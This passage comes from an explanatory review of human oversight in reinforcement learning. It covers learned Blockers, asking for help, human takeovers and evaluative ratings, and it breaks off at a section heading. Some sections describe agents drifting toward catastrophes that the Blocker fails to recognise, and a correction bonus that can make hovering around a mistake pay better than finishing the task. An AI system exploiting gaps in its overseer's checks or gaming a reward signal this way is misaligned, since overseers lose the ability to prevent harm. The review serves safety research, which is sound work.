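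Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and trained it again. The death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, a twentieth of what it had been.

At 0.8 seconds per frame, they could check only 1,500 frames in 20 minutes, so they probably did not look at all 20,000 one by one. They describe cleaning labels either by reviewing whole episodes or by looking for frames where the Blocker disagrees with the label. The second method is quick because a network that has learned the general pattern will often score a mislabelled frame correctly.

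The paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong or in what way, but a few mistakes can be enough to make the Blocker unsafe. Suppose the trainer reacts too late to 6 out of 120 catastrophic actions, so the system stores them as safe. If each of the six resembles many correctly labelled examples, they will hardly affect the Blocker. But if all six come from the only part of the screen where one kind of death happens, the Blocker will learn to allow that kind of death.

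The factor of 20 is a rough guide at best. The first Blocker's average combines a long period with few deaths and a later one with many, so it depends heavily on when the agent found the gap. Another agent might have found it sooner or not at all, and Saunders and colleagues don't say how many agents they trained with each Blocker.

### Why later data differ from the labels

A classifier usually works well on new data that resemble its training data. The Blocker is trained on the actions of an agent that has just started learning, but it then has to classify the actions of an agent that keeps changing, or of a different agent altogether.

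Suppose that during labelling, 99 out of 100 catastrophic proposals are of a kind the Blocker always catches, and one is of a kind it misses half the time. Its miss rate is 0.5%. The agent gets a penalty every time it proposes an action of the first kind, so it gradually stops proposing them. If the second kind later makes up 80 out of 100 catastrophic proposals, the miss rate rises to 40%, even though the Blocker has not changed.

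This drift is systematic because penalties push the agent away from the catastrophes the Blocker recognises, and if an unrecognised one earns points, the agent learns to repeat it. Testing the Blocker on frames set aside from the labelling phase cannot reveal the problem, because those frames come from the same beginner agent as the Blocker's training frames.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) report results that fit this pattern in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. In one of their tasks, Island Navigation, the agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into the water. A Blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps caught 96% of the catastrophic actions in a held-out test. Yet the agent it supervised still fell into the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 times for an agent without a Blocker.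 A Blocker that caught 96% of catastrophic actions during training should have prevented far more falls. Prakash and colleagues don't investigate the difference, so a shift in the data is the most likely explanation but not a confirmed one.

### Labelling again and giving reasons

The most direct answer is to repeat the labelling phase. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the trainer come back when the agent's behaviour starts to change and label the situations it now reaches. They didn't do this in their experiments, and in Road Runner they corrected old labels instead of collecting new ones.

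The human time a later phase takes depends on how well the Blocker is working. New examples are extremely rare if it works well and the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, but they may be plentiful if it has failed. The Road Runner agent's death rate eventually rose almost to the level without oversight. A trainer returning then would have seen an attempted catastrophe every few hundred frames, but many catastrophes would already have happened.

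Trainers could also add reasons to their labels, which might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. Suppose every blocked shot in the data was fired near the left edge of the screen. The labels would fit the rules "never shoot under a barrier" and "never shoot near the left edge" equally well. A trainer could show which is right by marking the barrier as the reason. Saunders and colleagues did not test this idea. They note that it would add labelling work, but the addition would be small if only blocked actions needed a reason. At five seconds each, 120 reasons would add ten minutes to the 4.4 hours in Pong.

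### Agents that build a model

Saunders and colleagues hope that a model-based agent, which plans by predicting the effects of its actions, could recognise a catastrophic action without ever trying it. Chemists similarly know to avoid certain substances that nobody has been exposed to.

Prakash and colleagues combined a model-based agent with a Blocker. The agent first explored at random for 50 episodes to learn how the grid works. For the next 150 episodes it planned by simulating many random sequences of actions, picking the one with the highest predicted reward and carrying out its first action. They then used the successful attempts to start training a model-free agent. A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps at the start, and a Blocker trained on those steps then took over.

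They also compared Blockers trained on data from this agent with Blockers trained on data from a model-free one. In the table, precision is the share of blocks that were correct, and recall is the share of catastrophic actions that the Blocker caught:

| Labelled steps | Precision, model-based | Precision, model-free | Recall, model-based | Recall, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 53% | 100% | 98% |
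| 750 | 80% | 52% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 70% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Prakash and colleagues write that the model-based data gave higher recall on average, but their own figures average 98% for model-based data and 98.5% for model-free. The model-based data did improve precision, so Blockers trained on it made fewer needless blocks but did not miss fewer catastrophes.

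The complete system caused 22 catastrophes in Island Navigation, compared with 157 for the model-free agent with its Blocker. The model-based agent without a Blocker caused 100, because learning its model on this small grid included falling into the water.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

The trainer could step in only when the agent or the Blocker sends a request, instead of watching continuously. If an agent spends 99% of its time far from any danger and the trainer can safely ignore those frames, the 110 days in the Pong calculation fall to about one.

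The difficulty is deciding when to consult the trainer. Saunders and colleagues require the system, for every new kind of catastrophe, either to block the action itself or to make sure a person is watching. If the environment allows a delay, the system can block any unfamiliar action and let the trainer judge it later.

Disagreement among several trained copies of the policy is a common sign that a situation is unfamiliar, so the system requests help when their proposed actions differ too much. *ThriftyDAgger*, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes, also requests help when the robot's estimated chance of completing the task is low. The thresholds determine how often it requests help, and the method works only as well as its estimates of unfamiliarity and of success.

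*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives driving-simulator examples of both ways a fixed threshold can fail. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to intervene, but the copies agreed too closely to trigger a request. In the other, the system requested help on a curve that the agent could already handle.

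Their own method, AIM, learns to predict when the expert would step in. It stores the expert's actions and compares them with what the agent would now do in the same states. The expert's action gets a target of −1, and the agent's gets +1 if it differs too much. As the agent improves, the targets change without any new labels. This is an advantage over HIRL's labels, which only record the trainer's judgement of an action the agent once proposed. But an action can differ from the expert's without being dangerous, so AIM would need other labels to tell catastrophes from harmless differences.

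AIM requests help when its prediction is in the top 5% of its predictions for past states, and it keeps updating this cut-off. After 2,000 steps of expert help, its agents completed 82% of their test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert.

The expert, however, was a program, and during the warm-up phase it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. AIM assumes the same rule, so the experiment does not show whether AIM can predict when real people would intervene. The top 5% cut-off also sets roughly how many states count as doubtful, rather than how much risk is acceptable.

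### What a proof about asking for help requires

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn safely by asking for help, even if some mistakes are permanent. The paper starts with a case in which an agent can't learn safely without help. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that learns only by trying actions may therefore be stuck with low reward after its first try.

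In their model, when the agent reaches a state too different from those it knows, it asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there. The number of questions grows more slowly than time, and so does the regret, which is the reward the mentor would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. In the long run, the agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks.

The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states, and applies less the more they differ. This requires a good measure of similarity, because two screens may differ by only a few pixels even when only one shows a shot about to hit a barrier.

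The guarantee also weakens quickly when it takes many numbers to describe a state. With $n$ numbers and $T$ steps, the bound on the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

After a million steps, this factor is 0.03 if $n = 1$ but 0.53 if $n = 10$. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, so the proof shows that safe learning by asking is possible in principle but guarantees little for such a game.

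### What an unblocked action tells the system

When the trainer lets an action through, HIRL stores it as safe. This is reasonable if the trainer watches every frame and can block an action by pressing a button. When intervening takes effort, people may let a bad action pass.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this decision. A person compares the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and subtracts the effort of intervening, $c$:

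$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\text{value of own action} - \text{expected value of robot's action} - c)$$

$\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is zero. If the person's own action is better by 2, they intervene 84% of the time when the effort is 1 and 16% of the time when it is 3. At the higher effort, a system that treated silence as approval would label the same bad behaviour as safe in about five cases out of six.

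Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a hole. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. But it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait and see before taking control.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take the recent past into account when deciding whether to intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 transitions. The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not someone intervened. But people stepped in when the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal over the preceding steps.

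A Blocker that receives one picture and one action cannot reproduce such decisions. It can still work for rules like those in Pong and Space Invaders, where the trainer blocks an action because of what the action is about to do. An engineer should therefore find out what the trainer is reacting to before choosing the Blocker's inputs.

### Substitutes that adapt during training

Recent robot systems use a lack of progress as the signal to intervene. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how close a robot arm is to completing its task. If the estimate stays flat or falls for several steps, a second policy steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled the arm for 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under a standard method.

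The network that decides when to intervene and its threshold both stay fixed while the robot learns. Deng and colleagues warn that recovery may be less reliable for failures that the stored attempts don't cover, a problem the Blocker also has.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets the substitute keep learning alongside the robot. The substitute chooses between leaving the robot in control, guiding it back to a demonstrated path, and running a program written around the task. It must periodically leave the robot alone for a while, because a substitute that always stepped in would get no evidence that the robot no longer needed help. On one task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as the robot improved.

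People controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 18.84% for the earlier version and 54.03% for the standard method on the same five tasks. But people and the automatic helpers together controlled it for 56% of the steps.

Only part of the gain comes from learning when to help. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the robot's success rate fell to zero on both tasks. When they kept it but chose between the helpers at random with fixed probabilities, the robot succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. They did not test the system without the unassisted periods.

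Both systems are designed mainly to detect a lack of progress, so they can miss a robot that is doing something dangerous while making good progress towards its goal. Lin and colleagues kept a human operator as a safety backup, and most of the remaining takeovers came early in training, when the robot could still get into unsafe states.

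## Taking over the controls and learning from the corrections

A block stops a single action, but many robot tasks go wrong gradually, and correcting them takes several steps. Suppose a robot arm is pushing a memory card into its slot at an angle. The trainer can take over with a hand controller, pull the arm back, line up the card and let the robot continue. The robot's stored data now includes both its own bad push and the trainer's correction, and the engineer has to decide how the robot should learn from each.

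Four methods give different answers:

- Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, treat the correction as an example to copy.
- Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, treat the takeover as a sign that the action just before it was bad.
- Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat the correction as extra experience for an off-policy algorithm, which judges it by the task's own reward. Their system is called HIL-SERL.
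- Teegavarapu and colleagues, in Q-OIL, treat the correction as a hint about where to explore.

This choice affects what the robot picks up from an imperfect trainer. The entries below follow from how each method learns, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Method | Late takeover | Early takeover | Clumsy correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies last-moment rescues | Copies ordinary steering and sees few recoveries | Copies the clumsiness |
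| RLIF | Avoids the final steps before the rescue, and earlier mistakes more weakly | Avoids harmless actions | Suffers little if the timing is good |
| HIL-SERL | Sees what the mistake leads to, but few early corrections | Gets little practice and may overrate its chances | Can improve on it by exploring |
| Q-OIL | Explores around the rescue and gets no extra sign that the first mistake was bad | Leans towards the trainer's way of doing the task | Tries the clumsy actions, then mostly drops them |

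### Copying the correction

A robot that only copies recorded demonstrations struggles once a small error puts it in a situation they don't cover. In an older method, DAgger, a person supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches, while control switches randomly between the person and the learner. But people steer badly when their movements only sometimes have an effect. Kelly and colleagues note that this feels like a delay in the controls, and that people may change how they steer in response.

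With HG-DAgger, the trainer takes over when the situation looks unsafe and keeps full control until handing it back. The system records only the trainer's actions during these recoveries and trains the policy to imitate them. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test included too little driving to be statistically convincing.

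They also say the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give an example in which a robot veers off its path and the trainer steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees at the last moment, but may not learn to stay on the path. In their experiments, the policy learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, even though late takeovers expose the robot to a wider range of situations.

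Their trainers tended to take over late. Some didn't react in time, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the robot would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect trainers to wait longer as the robot improves and they come to trust it.

Their remedy is to ask trainers afterwards how much error they had let build up. Suppose an attentive trainer takes over when the total error in a stretch of driving exceeds 3, and a distracted trainer when it exceeds 20. If the distracted trainer took over in one stretch and the attentive trainer let another pass, the distracted trainer's stretch was worse, because its error was above 20 and the other's was at most 3. If the attentive trainer took over and the distracted trainer did not, the stretches can't be ranked, because the first error was above 3 and the second could be anything up to 20. From many such comparisons, the system learns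 to estimate how much error each action adds, including actions that nobody corrected. This reduced crashes in simulated driving.

### Penalising the action before the takeover

RLIF, which taught the simulated spacecraft never to approach the ground, uses no reward except the −1 for the step just before a takeover. Luo and colleagues argue that it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver, for example, might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained with RLIF can learn to avoid situations that need hard braking, rather than learning to brake hard by copying the driver.

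The penalty also spreads back to earlier mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last action before the takeover has a value of −1, and an action nine steps earlier has a value of $-0.9^9$, or about −0.39, if the car would otherwise keep drifting. A late takeover therefore still penalizes the first mistake, though less strongly, while a mistake that never leads to a takeover receives no penalty.

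The method depends on when the trainer steps in. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers of different skill, whom they scored as a percentage of an expert's performance. With informed timing, the trainer usually took over when a separate value function rated the trainer's action clearly above the robot's. With random timing, the takeovers had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. These are the average scores on a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk:

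| Trainer's skill | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

In the last column, the trainer took over at random 85% of the time, and the robot ended up almost exactly as good as its trainer. RLIF did much the same when the timing was random, although its middle score varied by 50 points between runs. When the timing was informed, the trainer's skill hardly mattered.

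That last result flatters the method a little. The value function that chose the moments to intervene could be far better than the policy that did the steering, so a "20% trainer" could be a very good judge who was bad at the controls. When Luo and colleagues made the judge less accurate, the robot's performance fell too. Their theoretical bound reflects the same division of labour:

$$V^* - V^{\text{learned}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{judge}},\; V^* - V^{\text{trainer}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

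Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value, $\delta$ is how large a mistake the trainer tolerates, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy differs from the judge's and the trainer's. The learned policy falls short of the best policy by no more than the judge's or the trainer's policy does, whichever is better, plus an allowance for tolerated mistakes. This allowance can be large. It is 5 when $\delta$ is 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

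RLIF also worked when a real person took over the controls. In about 20 minutes, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth 95% of the time.

### Corrections as extra experience

HIL-SERL rewards the robot only when it completes the task. It stores the trainer's correction steps in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training. The robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its samples from each memory. If there are 1,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 correction steps and 9,000 robot steps, the algorithm samples each correction step six times as often as each robot step.

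The algorithm scores all this experience by the task's reward, so the robot can do better than its trainer. With similar amounts of human help, HIL-SERL inserted a memory card in all 100 tests, compared with 29 for HG-DAgger, and took 4.8 seconds instead of 8.3. Without corrections, but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, its success rate was 48% on this task and zero on assembling a car dashboard.

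But Luo and colleagues warn trainers against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, especially early on, because these inflate the robot's value estimates. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the trainer needs five steps to complete the task after the robot's bad push. If the value of success passes back through all five steps, the push gets an estimated value of $0.9^5$, or 0.59. That is correct if the robot could make the same recovery. If the robot would succeed only one time in ten from there, the correct value is about 0.06.

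If the values were stored in a table, the robot's own poor choices after the push would keep the estimate low, because the update uses the action the robot itself would take next. A neural network has been trained only on the trainer's successful steps from that point, and it probably extends their high values to actions the robot has never tried there.

The advice is hard to follow at the start, when a robot can do little by itself. Luo and colleagues themselves made long takeovers in that phase. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* even has the operator complete the whole task in the first three to five episodes. A few such episodes may do no harm if the robot then practises alone. Lin and colleagues point out that too much help later in training limits the practice the robot still needs.

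Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to take the undeserved credit away. Their system, PACT, uses a model of task progress to find where the robot started to go wrong before a takeover. It then compares the estimated values of two actions at the moment of the takeover:

$$A = \max\{Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{trainer}}),\; 0\}$$

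If the robot's action has an estimated value of 0.8 and the trainer's has 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 higher for the action the trainer overrode. PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the targets for the steps leading to the takeover. It subtracts least from the earliest steps because they may have been reasonable exploration. When the trainer takes over long after the robot's first mistake, PACT therefore subtracts little from the target for that mistake.

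On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the trainer's share of the steps was 32.3% instead of 47.1%. PACT also pushes the policy directly towards the trainer's action and away from the policy's own action, so the corrected values explain only part of this gain. The method assumes that the trainer's action is the better one.

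### When people step in and how well they steer

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested that assumption with eight trainers. All of them knew how to control robots remotely, and each supervised the robot on all three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL's algorithm. In these 24 runs, a person was steering in about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 transitions. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and its value function for each task.

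As described earlier, people stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, and the quality of its latest action had little effect on their decision. This was true of all eight participants. But they were meant to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow, so the task itself may have encouraged this pattern.

More surprisingly, the corrections were worse than the demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps needed to reach the goal after it by the number needed after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 83% of takeovers the robot advanced toward the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further away than when the takeover began.

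The ratio exaggerates small delays near the goal. An action that wastes four steps scores 3 when the goal was two steps away, but only 1.2 when it was 20 steps away. Even so, the trainer's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, so PACT's assumption would be wrong in at least three out of ten.

People also often chose a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot learned to grasp it from the right. A trainer sees what the robot does but not the rest of its policy, so they can't know which approach it is close to mastering. If the robot copies such corrections exactly, it may end up unable to settle on either grasp.

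This finding also complicates the previous one, because some corrections may have been different from the reference policy's approach rather than bad. The policy learned one way of doing the task and may have had little experience of others, so its value function could underrate a good grasp from the other side.

*ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, likewise treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad steering. It also cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot jump abruptly and behave worse afterwards.

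### How a bonus can reward the mistake

Q-OIL gives the robot a bonus for corrected steps. The task's reward can outweigh this bonus if the robot finds a better way, which allows for unreliable corrections. The policy also weakly imitates the corrections.

The danger, as explained earlier for a single correction, is that the bonus spreads back to the mistake before it. It gets worse if the robot can repeat the cycle. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99 in their main experiments, with a reward of 1 for success. Suppose the robot makes a mistake, then the correction, then the mistake again, and so on without end. With a single value estimate, the bonuses add up to

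$$0.025 \times (0.99 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^5 + \dots) \approx 1.24$$

This is more than the robot can get from completing the task, so a bonus that looks forty times smaller than the reward can make hovering around the mistake the best plan.

Q-OIL's two value estimates prevent this. Their targets are:

$$\text{task target} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

$$\text{optimistic target} = r + \text{bonus} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

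The bonus is zero unless the trainer was steering. It counts only once, for the corrected step, because both targets use the task estimate for all later steps. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to repeat the cycle endlessly.

Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrate the leak in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent must reach a fixed goal with help from an imperfect expert. With one estimate, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, whereas with two, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

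The separation isn't complete, because a neural network can still extend the bonus to similar states and actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues also argue that the bonus fades as takeovers become rare. It fades slowly, because the stored corrections keep their bonuses. If the trainer steers for 20% of the first 5,000 steps and never again, corrections still make up 10% of the memory after 10,000 steps. The remaining effect should do little harm, since close to the goal a bonus of 0.025 is worth a detour of only two or three steps.

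### Results with people and real robots

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL did best and needed fewer takeovers. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. RLIF and HIL-SERL's algorithm failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Both had succeeded with real trainers in their own papers, so this shows that they need more experience than these limits allowed.

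One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. They compared it with the same training without the bonus, so the difference shows what the bonus adds:

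| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

These results rest on few tests. The pouring figures come from ten attempts each, so the difference is seven successes against three. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants in simulated tasks are a small basis for general claims about people, and that they tested Q-OIL only on tabletop tasks. Q-OIL's advantage also depended on the trainer and was largest with the weakest ones. When simulated trainers made perfect corrections, most methods learned well, including HG-DAgger.

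### Allowing for imperfect takeovers

Other methods try to account for why the trainer stepped in, or to rely less on the trainer's timing. Korkmaz and Bıyık also use their model of when people intervene to train the robot. Their system, MILE, learns the robot's policy and what the trainer expects the robot to do at the same time. When the trainer doesn't intervene, MILE treats this as evidence that the expected action was good enough, but it doesn't require the robot to copy exactly what it did.

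With one person supervising, MILE reached 80% success on the block task from Korkmaz and Bıyık's user study after four rounds of three attempts each. But they assume that the trainer's expectations are accurate. A nervous beginner who expects the robot to fail may take over when it was doing fine, and MILE would then infer the wrong thing about the robot's behaviour.

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, have a second learning agent decide when the person takes over. When this agent requests help, the person steers for a fixed number of steps, then judges whether the request made sense and whether this bout of steering was better than the last. The agent that requests help learns from these judgements. The agent that performs the task receives −1 for the step before each request. It doesn't train on the person's actions,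 so it cannot copy clumsy steering.

The students who tested the method had little or no experience of the driving simulator, and its controls had random delays. The trained agents completed 40% of their test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. The students were involved in about 40% of the steps, whereas RLIF needed constant attention. They rated their anxiety at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for RLIF.

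In the test drives, however, the agents had a higher average safety cost than RLIF's agents (5.8 against 3.9). This cost counts collisions and leaving the road, so the agents may simply have driven further before failing. Xue and colleagues also assume that people's judgements after the event are accurate, even if their steering is not. In one simulated task, average scores fell from 94 to 31 when the trainer steered for ten steps at a time instead of four.

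### Whether simulated trainers are a fair test

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most of these comparisons replace the trainer with a program. The program often behaves exactly as the method assumes people do. RLIF's simulated trainers intervened when the robot's action was worth clearly less than their own, and those in MILE followed that method's own model of intervention. Such tests show that a method works if its assumption about people is true.

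Teegavarapu and colleagues examined how much the choice of simulated trainer affects the outcome. Their own simulated trainer measures how much the estimated value of the robot's situation has changed over the last nine steps. They chose the settings that best predicted real takeovers, which gave a threshold of −0.158. Because this threshold is negative, the simulated trainer reacts mainly to a clear loss of progress, although the researchers describe the trigger as stalling.

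They compared it with two alternatives on takeovers they had set aside for testing, using precision (how many predicted takeovers really happened) and recall (how many real ones the model predicted):

| Simulated trainer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress was the best predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. The model leaves out much of what makes a person step in at a particular moment.

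A simulated trainer may still be useful if the methods that work best with it also work best with people. The researchers ranked the six methods by their final success with the four real trainers, and again with each simulated one. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was exactly 1 for the progress-based trainer and lower for both alternatives. HG-DAgger looked better with the trainer that reacted to bad actions, and HIL-SERL's algorithm looked better with random takeovers. Changing only when the simulated trainer steps in could therefore change which method a researcher judges best.

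A random order of six methods would match perfectly only once in 720 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure chance. But swapping two neighbouring methods would have lowered the correlation to 0.94, and four people on two tasks are too few to establish the order of methods with similar results. A matching order also doesn't mean that the success rates match.

The progress-based trainer uses the same settings for every person and every stage of training. If Zhu and colleagues are right that people step in later as they come to trust the robot, a trainer with a fixed threshold cannot show how well a method handles that change.

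## Praising and criticising actions

A block or a takeover changes what happens next, while a rating comes only after the agent has acted. Ratings therefore can't prevent a catastrophe, but they require much less of the trainer. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare this kind of trainer to a sports coach, whose feedback can help an athlete even if the coach could never perform at the same level.

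If the engineer and the trainer understand a rating differently, the agent can learn something nobody wanted, even though every single rating was sensible.

### What a rating can mean

Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for a step towards a door. The robot could treat this as a point to collect, and try to collect as many points as possible over time. It could conclude that the step is what a perfectly trained robot would do there. Or it could conclude that the step was better than what it usually does there. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, write these interpretations as formulas:

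| Meaning of the rating | Formula | Algorithm that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to be maximised | $R(s,a)$ | Q-learning |
| Judgement against a fixed ideal | 1 if $a$ is the ideal action in $s$, otherwise 0 | TAMER |
| Judgement relative to current behaviour | $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, explained below | COACH |

Knox and Stone (2014) describe their method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. TAMER assigns each rating to the actions the trainer was probably reacting to, trains a model to predict the trainer's rating of any action in any state, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

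This amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, because TAMER ignores the ratings that later actions might earn. The trainer is therefore supposed to consider an action's later effects when rating it. If the trainer instead rates only the immediate result, TAMER favours actions with immediate benefits and performs badly, as Shah and colleagues found in a simulated grid.

### The advantage function and COACH

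MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people rate an action by comparing it with the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage function expresses this comparison:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the policy from the start. Suppose an agent can choose between three routes worth 2, 5 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about $5 - 2 = 3$. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about $5 - 10 = -5$. The advantage of the best route shrinks towards zero, because taking it is no longer better than what the agent usually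 does.

A trainer who rates actions this way will praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it later. The trainer will also praise a skill less as the agent masters it, and praise large improvements more than small ones. Animal trainers use all these strategies deliberately.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the rating to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)\, \frac{f}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

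The numbers $\theta$ define the policy, $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the trainer's rating. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves $\theta$ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for how often the agent takes it. If an agent chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the common one receives nine times as many ratings, which would dominate the updates without the correction. If the trainer says nothing, $f$ is zero and the policy doesn't change.

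MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum if the trainer's ratings equal the advantage function on average. Whether they do depends on how well people can estimate the agent's policy by watching it.

Shah and colleagues found that COACH wrongly omits the discount factor when it handles the other kinds of rating. In one of their examples, going left earns 4 points and then 10 more a step later, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth $4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent should go right, but COACH counts 14 points for left and goes that way. Their corrected version, E-COACH, discounts the ratings.

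### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's ratings depend on the agent's earlier behaviour. They asked online volunteers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The volunteers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it behaved badly by walking straight through the green squares, behaved passably by taking a detour around them, or behaved well by taking the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. All the volunteers therefore saw the same first step in that round, but after different histories:

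| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it when it was not. An algorithm that assumes a fixed standard would treat these ratings as contradictory evidence about whether the step is correct.

However, the results only partly fit the advantage function. If people judged purely by comparison, those who had already watched the detour twice should have rated the step about zero, and those who had seen the dog do better should have rated it lowest. The lowest mean came after mediocre behaviour, although the difference between the mediocre and good groups was not statistically significant. Many people apparently disliked the detour itself, except when the dog had previously done worse. Individual ratings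 varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every group.

### How fading praise can undo a skill

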